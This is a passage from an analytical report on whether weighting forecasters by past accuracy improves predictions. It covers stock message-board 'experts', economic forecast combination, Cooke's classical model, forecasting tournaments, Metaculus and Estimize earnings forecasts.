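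These methods were at some disadvantage in the comparison because three of the four were designed to work with a program's reading of each post, and Bouadjenek and colleagues judged users by whether stocks beat the market over weeks, not whether they rose the next day.

Users who met only the 80% condition on their last 20 posts were right 54.0% of the time afterwards. Adding the long-term record and the five-day requirement apparently raised that to 77%, an increase that is hard to explain.

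Chance is not a plausible explanation for the 77% accuracy. Two years of forecasts for 500 stocks, with 4% coverage, would include about 10,000 calls. Even if each of the 500 trading days counted as only one independent observation, the standard error would be 2.2 percentage points, and 77% is 27 points above the 50% expected by chance.

Real skill could produce the result in principle. Suppose 15% of the users who pass the 20-post test are right 77% of the time, and the other 85% are guessing. Together they would be right about 54% of the time. A perfect long-term filter would remove the guessers, leaving a group that is right 77% of the time.

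That explanation conflicts with the fact that the best users of 2022 were right only about half the time in 2023. If there were a stable group of forecasters who were right 77% of the time, many of them should have been among those users, whose average accuracy in 2023 should then have been well above 50%. Skill that lasted only a few months could explain the drop, but then a two-year record wouldn't be a good way to find it.

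The accuracy is also far higher than we would expect from the estimates earlier in this report. With a prior worth 100 calls, a user would need about 182 right calls out of 200 to have an estimated accuracy of 77%. A user who barely met the long-term condition, with 130 right out of 200, would have an estimated accuracy of 60%.

Long trends could help unskilled users to qualify. Someone who wrote 25 posts in two years, all of them bullish and all during a single eight-week rally, could meet both conditions without ever making a forecast in a falling market. That user's next bullish call would be right whenever the rally continued for another day.

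Few stocks trend reliably enough to rise on close to 65% of days over two years. If a stock had an even chance of rising each day, that share would be nearly seven standard errors above the expected 50%. Trends might add a few percentage points to the accuracy of next-day calls, but they are unlikely to add 23.

Tuning could add a few more points, since Zhou and colleagues tried various settings before choosing the five-day minimum. If they had tried 20 unrelated versions, each with a standard error of 2.2 points, the best would beat the average by about four points through luck. Versions of the same rule usually give similar results, so the real gain from luck was probably smaller.

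Using outcomes before they were known could produce a figure about as high as the one reported, even if the users had no skill. In the earlier example, counting today's call in users' records made users who guessed by coin toss appear right 81% of the time, and the printed algorithm doesn't rule out that mistake.

This explanation is doubtful too. The same mistake should have raised the accuracy of users chosen on their last 20 posts alone, but the paper reports 54.0% for them. The mistake could explain the gap only if the researchers calculated the two figures differently. They were also careful about timing elsewhere. Their price data stopped at the previous day's close, and they criticise other studies for letting information from the test period into the training data.

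### Spreading expert calls to other stocks

Because experts covered so few stocks, Zhou and colleagues built a second model that passes the experts' calls on to related stocks, which are those in the same industry or whose prices have recently moved together. If an expert is bullish on one chipmaker, the model may raise its forecast for others. After two steps of passing calls between related stocks, the calls reached about 89% of stocks.

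The model also used past prices and company data, and the researchers tested it on 2022 and 2023. They report its accuracy with and without the expert signal, where "without" seems to mean stocks that had no expert call of their own and relied on calls passed on from other stocks. StockNet is a set of stocks that researchers often use to compare forecasting models.

| Group of stocks | Without expert signal | With expert signal | Expected gain if 4% of forecasts were 77.26% accurate |
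|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | 57.66% | 57.83% | 0.78 points |
| S&P 500 | 54.94% | 55.02% | 0.89 points |
| StockNet | 53.82% | 54.81% | 0.94 points |

The last column assumes that experts covered 4% of stock-days in each group and that the model always followed them. StockNet's actual gain of 0.99 points is about what we would expect, but the gains for the other two groups, 0.17 and 0.08 points, are much smaller. Coverage may have been lower in those groups, or the model may have overruled some expert calls, but the figures don't establish that the signal was 77% accurate in every group.

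The reported return of about 30% raises a similar doubt, because it seems low for calls with a 77% chance of being right. If a stock's daily returns follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2%, such a call would earn an average of about 1.5% a day. Experts covering 4% of the S&P 500 would make about 20 of these calls daily. The strategy held about 100 positions, half of them bets on a rise and half on a fall. If it had included those 20 calls and earned nothing on the other 80 positions, it would have averaged about 0.3% a day, or 75% a year before compounding.

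That is still a high return, and the model did much better than the price-based models in the same comparison, most of which were right between 49% and 51% of the time. Passing expert calls between related stocks, with no other data, gave accuracies of about 52% to 57%, so the expert calls probably contained useful information even if something inflated the 77%.

### What a replication would need

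Zhou and colleagues tested four published selection methods on several years of new data, so their comparison is a kind of replication. All four did worse than the original papers might have suggested. A method that selects people on one site, in one market, can easily pick up features of that market that later disappear.

The researchers' own rule would be fairly easy to test in the same way. The test needs only users' tags, the times of their posts and daily closing prices, and the researchers have put code online. Their data end in 2023, so posts from 2024 onwards could not have influenced the thresholds. One year of posts about 500 stocks, at 4% coverage, would provide about 5,000 expert calls.

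A replication should report accuracy separately for experts and inverse experts. The 77.26% figure combines the two groups, so it doesn't show whether reversing inverse experts' calls works as well as following experts' calls. The replication should also report accuracy for users with at least 100 earlier calls. If those users were still right about 77% of the time, with unsettled calls left out of their records, that would be strong evidence of skill. If their accuracy fell to between 54% and 60%, the rule's performance would be much closer to that of the earlier rules.

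## Performance weighting in other kinds of forecasting

For more than 50 years, economists have compared simple averages of forecasts with averages that give better forecasters more weight, and the simple averages have repeatedly done surprisingly well. Weighting by past performance has worked better with panels of scientific experts and in forecasting tournaments, although some of the published gains come from other changes made at the same time.

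### Economic forecasts

In 2004, James Stock and Mark Watson compared many ways of combining economic forecasts. The best ones often made little or no use of past errors, according to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017). Stock and Watson called the repeated success of simple averages the "forecast combination puzzle", since forecasters are almost never equally good.

The usual explanation is that the best weights have to be estimated from past errors, and this adds new errors, as it does with short records on stock boards. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points. The best weights are 59% and 41%, but they reduce the average squared error by only about 3% compared with equal weights. An economist would need roughly 30 past forecasts from each person, or more than seven years of quarterly figures, before expecting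 estimated weights to help at all. If the standard deviations were 1.0 and 2.0, the best weights would reduce the average squared error by 36%, and a handful of past forecasts would be enough.

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, describes a 2011 study in which Graham Elliott calculated the most that the best weights could gain. That gain was often too small to make up for the error in estimating the weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that the economy can change, which makes past errors a poor guide to future ones.

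A test may also fail to detect a real improvement. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) points out that two combinations of the same models share those models' errors, and that the variation from these errors can easily obscure the effect of changing the weights. Simple averages may therefore look unbeatable partly because the tests are too weak.

Weights should help more when some members of the group are much worse than others. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that equal averaging across panels of AI language models was competitive when every model was strong but became fragile when the panels included unreliable ones.

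Performance weighting gave mixed results for pandemic forecasts. In *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), weights based on past performance generally improved combinations of computer models. For combinations of human forecasts, the weights helped when the researchers filled in skipped forecasts based on the crowd's forecasts, but were useless or harmful with another method of filling the gaps. The choice of method also matters for stock boards, where most users don't post on most days.

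### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed a way of weighting experts in 1988, and analysts have since used it for volcanic eruptions, melting ice sheets and food poisoning. The experts estimate quantities that nobody can yet measure. They also answer perhaps ten test questions from their own field whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

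The analyst then calculates two scores. Statistical accuracy measures how plausible the expert's results would be if the stated probabilities were right. With ten questions, about one true value should fall outside the expert's ranges. The chance of three or more falling outside is about 7%, and the chance of five or more is only about 0.2%. Informativeness is higher for narrower ranges, so an expert can't do well just by giving ranges wide enough to include everything.

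An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if statistical accuracy is below a cut-off. Statistical accuracy usually affects the weight more because it falls steeply as misses increase. In the simplified version above, an expert with five misses would score about one-fortieth as much as one with three. In some studies, a single expert gets all the weight.

In early results, Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the researchers judged the weights using the same questions and formula they had used to set them.

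The weights gave less impressive results when tested on questions that hadn't been used to calculate them. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes the early attempts. Robert Clemen removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Cooke's weights performed better in 9 of 14 studies, which wasn't a significant difference. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they expanded the set to 40.

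Colson and Cooke argue that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Removing a question raises the weight of an expert who did badly on it, and the weights are then tested on that same question. They instead set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, using many different splits. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 newer studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the count to 42 of 49 studies.

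Those wins depend on how much one values narrow ranges. On the test questions, the weighted panels had lower average statistical accuracy than the equally weighted ones (0.43 against 0.54), but their ranges were narrow enough to give them a higher combined score. Someone who cared mainly about reliable ranges might have preferred equal weights.

Single estimates are closer to what a stock index needs. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of producing one:

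| Method | Typical error, relative to the best method |
|---|---|
| Average the experts' middle estimates | 1.65 |
| Combine their full probability distributions equally, then take the middle | 1.13 |
| Combine the distributions with performance weights, then take the middle | 1.00 |

Most of the improvement came from using the experts' uncertainty, and weighting added a smaller amount. Even that smaller gain may be overstated, because the comparison tested the weights on the same questions used to set them.

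A question about salmonella shows why the full distributions helped. The researchers asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive. The answer was 200. The experts' middle estimates averaged 533, while both combinations of their full distributions came close to 200. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that extreme estimates are common enough to make averages of single numbers unreliable. Up-or-down calls avoid this problem because forecasters don't estimate the size of the price change.

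The best evidence that experts differ in accuracy by more than luck comes from a shuffling test. Cooke and colleagues randomly swapped answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If the differences were only luck, the real panel's average accuracy should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck could account for the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

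*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe, who argued that ten questions are too few to set good weights and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, the weights depended heavily on which questions were used. When Cooke and colleagues set the weights on different groups of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of them had weights that ranged from zero to 100%.

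### The Good Judgment Project

Forecasting tournaments resemble message boards more closely, because many volunteers choose which questions to answer. IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a five-year tournament on predicting world events, which the Good Judgment Project won. The project's researchers used forecasters' track records to pick out a small group of "superforecasters".

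There is good evidence that people with accurate records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments tend to stay accurate (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021, *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*).

In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two seasons, either by trading on a prediction market or by stating probabilities. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities. But forecasts from teams were more accurate than market prices once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, and corrected the probabilities for systematic errors. Because they made all three changes together, the comparison doesn't show how much weighting by past accuracy helped.

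### Contribution weights

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, score people by how much worse the crowd would be without them. For each past event, they calculate the crowd's score with and without a person's forecast:

contribution = average of (crowd's score − crowd's score without this person)

For a yes-or-no event, the crowd's score is 100 − 100 × (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the average probability the crowd gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% always scores 75. People with negative contributions get no weight, and everyone else gets weight in proportion to their contribution.

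Suppose the constant bull, constant bear and switcher from the earlier trust coefficient example are the whole crowd, and each call counts as a 70% probability. The price goes up, down, up, down, and the switcher is right on the first three days. On the first day, the bull and the switcher are right, so the average probability given to a rise is 56.7% and the crowd scores 81.2. Without the bull, the average would be 50% and the score 75, so the bull contributes +6.2. Without the bear, the score would be 91, so the bear contributes −9.8.

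| Day | Price | Bull | Bear | Switcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up | +6.2 | −9.8 | +6.2 |
| 2 | Down | −9.8 | +6.2 | +6.2 |
| 3 | Up | +6.2 | −9.8 | +6.2 |
| 4 | Down | −7.1 | +16.9 | −7.1 |
| Average contribution | | −1.1 | +0.9 | +2.9 |
| Contribution weight | | 0 | 24% | 76% |
| Average of hit rate / crowd hit rate | | 0.75 | 1.13 | 1.13 |

Dividing by the crowd's hit rate rates the bear and the switcher equally, although the switcher was right more often. Contribution weights give the switcher more than three times the bear's weight, because wrong calls now count against a forecaster. The bear still gets some weight, but only for pulling a bullish crowd's average probability towards the middle.

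Budescu and Chen tested the method on 104 events from a public forecasting site, using forecasts from 420 people who had each answered at least ten questions. They set the weights for each event using the other 103 events.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Contribution weights | 88.3 |
| Equal weights, positive contributors only | 86.5 |
| Equal weights, all 420 people | 83.7 |
| Weights from each person's own scores, 220 people with the best scores | 80.1 |
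| Weights from each person's own scores, all 420 people | 77.4 |

Choosing whom to include produced about 60% of the gain, and unequal weights produced the rest. The poor results from weighting people by their own scores may not apply to other ways of using a track record. Those scores didn't adjust for difficulty, so people could look good by answering easy questions. Weights proportional to the scores would have been fairly similar for most people and could hardly have lowered the average by six points, so the weights used probably rose much more steeply with score. A stronger competing method would have compared each person with others on the same questions.

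The researchers then ran a walk-forward test on 90 new events, updating the weights as each event resolved. Contribution weights beat equal weights on 71 of them, and the average score rose from 83.6 to 87.9. The gains were large for military and political questions. For 19 business questions, the score barely changed, from 82.8 to 83.0, and for 16 questions about the economy it fell from 83.7 to 78.6. Both samples are small, but they cover the topics closest to share prices.

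Budescu and Chen also applied the weights to professional economists' forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey, covering 1999 to 2011. For inflation, weighting raised the average score from 57.9 to 61.0, compared with 57.2 for spreading the probability evenly over the seven possible ranges. For economic growth, it raised the score from 53.4 to 54.5, which was still lower than an even spread would have scored. Only 27% of the economists made positive contributions on both subjects, and 41% did so on only one.

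Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied contribution weights to several years of a geopolitical tournament. According to the Good Judgment Project's slides, *Contribution weighted model*, contribution weights did better than weights based on individual records and worked best when forecasters had training or worked in teams.

### Metaculus

Metaculus has years of track records, but using them has barely improved its forecasts. The site used to publish a "Metaculus Prediction", which adjusted each member's forecasts and weighted them by past performance. For questions settled in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the ordinary community forecast. The difference equals 0.1 points on Budescu and Chen's scale, on which contribution weights had gained about 4.5. Metaculus retired the weighted version in November 2024 and kept the community forecast, a median that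 gives recent predictions more weight and does not use track records.

A Metaculus employee's analysis, *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, also tested selection on 1,033 yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters each. Groups of the top 5 to 30 members, ranked by their records before each question opened, never clearly beat the whole crowd. Removing the worst 5 to 30 members made the forecasts slightly less accurate. The author suggests that the removed members may have been newcomers rather than bad forecasters, since everyone starts with a slightly negative reputation.

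The weighted Metaculus Prediction did best in most of these comparisons. But it also pushed forecasts towards 0% or 100%, which often improves a crowd's average, so the weights may explain only part of its advantage. The ranking was also based on reputation, which people gained partly by taking part, so the "best" members may not have been the most accurate.

### Company earnings

Estimize is a website where professionals and amateurs forecast companies' earnings. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* cites a 2015 study by Bliss and Nikolic in which the equal-weighted average of Estimize forecasts was more accurate than the average from Wall Street analysts 58% to 64% of the time.

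Estimize also produces a "Select Consensus", which gives more weight to contributors with good records. According to an article from the broker Interactive Brokers, it is closer than analysts' estimates to the reported results about 70% of the time. The increase from around 60% to 70% might come from the weights, but the two figures come from different sources and probably cover different companies and years. The company's own figure also doesn't show whether weighting helped, because it doesn't compare the Select Consensus with a simple average of the same Estimize forecasts.

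Even if weighting improves earnings forecasts, a trader might gain little from it. A share price depends partly on what investors already expect, so a company's shares can fall even when it reports higher profits.

### Which conditions price forecasts lack

| Setting | Evidence of lasting skill | Typical scored record | Form of forecast | Can forecasts change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panels | Clear differences in most panels | About 10 questions | Probability ranges | Rarely |
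| World-event tournaments | Good | Dozens of questions | Probabilities | Rarely |
| Economic surveys | Depends on the subject | Four forecasts a year | Numbers or probabilities | Sometimes, through policy |
| Company earnings | Untested here | Four results a year per company | Numbers | Sometimes, if managers aim for the consensus |
| Next-day price direction | Weak | Often about a dozen calls | Up or down | Yes, through trading |

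Next-day price forecasts have the advantage of being settled quickly and often, so a user who posts daily could build up 250 scored calls in a year. But few users post that often, and each call contains very little information about skill. On Budescu and Chen's scale, someone who correctly gives a 55% chance to one direction every day will average 75.25, compared with 75 for always saying 50%. The unweighted crowd in their main test scored 83.7. When even good forecasters score so close to guessing, it takes far more questions to tell people apart.

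The most important condition missing among online price forecasters is lasting skill. Ten questions can be enough to weight an expert panel because its members often differ enormously in skill. On StockTwits, users with good records kept very little of their lead in later forecasts.

Bullish and bearish tags also leave out how confident a user is. Someone who sees a 52% chance of a rise on Monday and a 70% chance on Tuesday posts the same tag on both days. An index gives both calls the same weight, and a researcher can't check whether the user is right more often when more confident. This would be the easiest condition to change, because a site could ask users for a probability.

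The effect of forecasts on prices is harder to avoid. Traders who copy a respected user may move a share price, whereas greater trust in an expert doesn't change how a volcano behaves.
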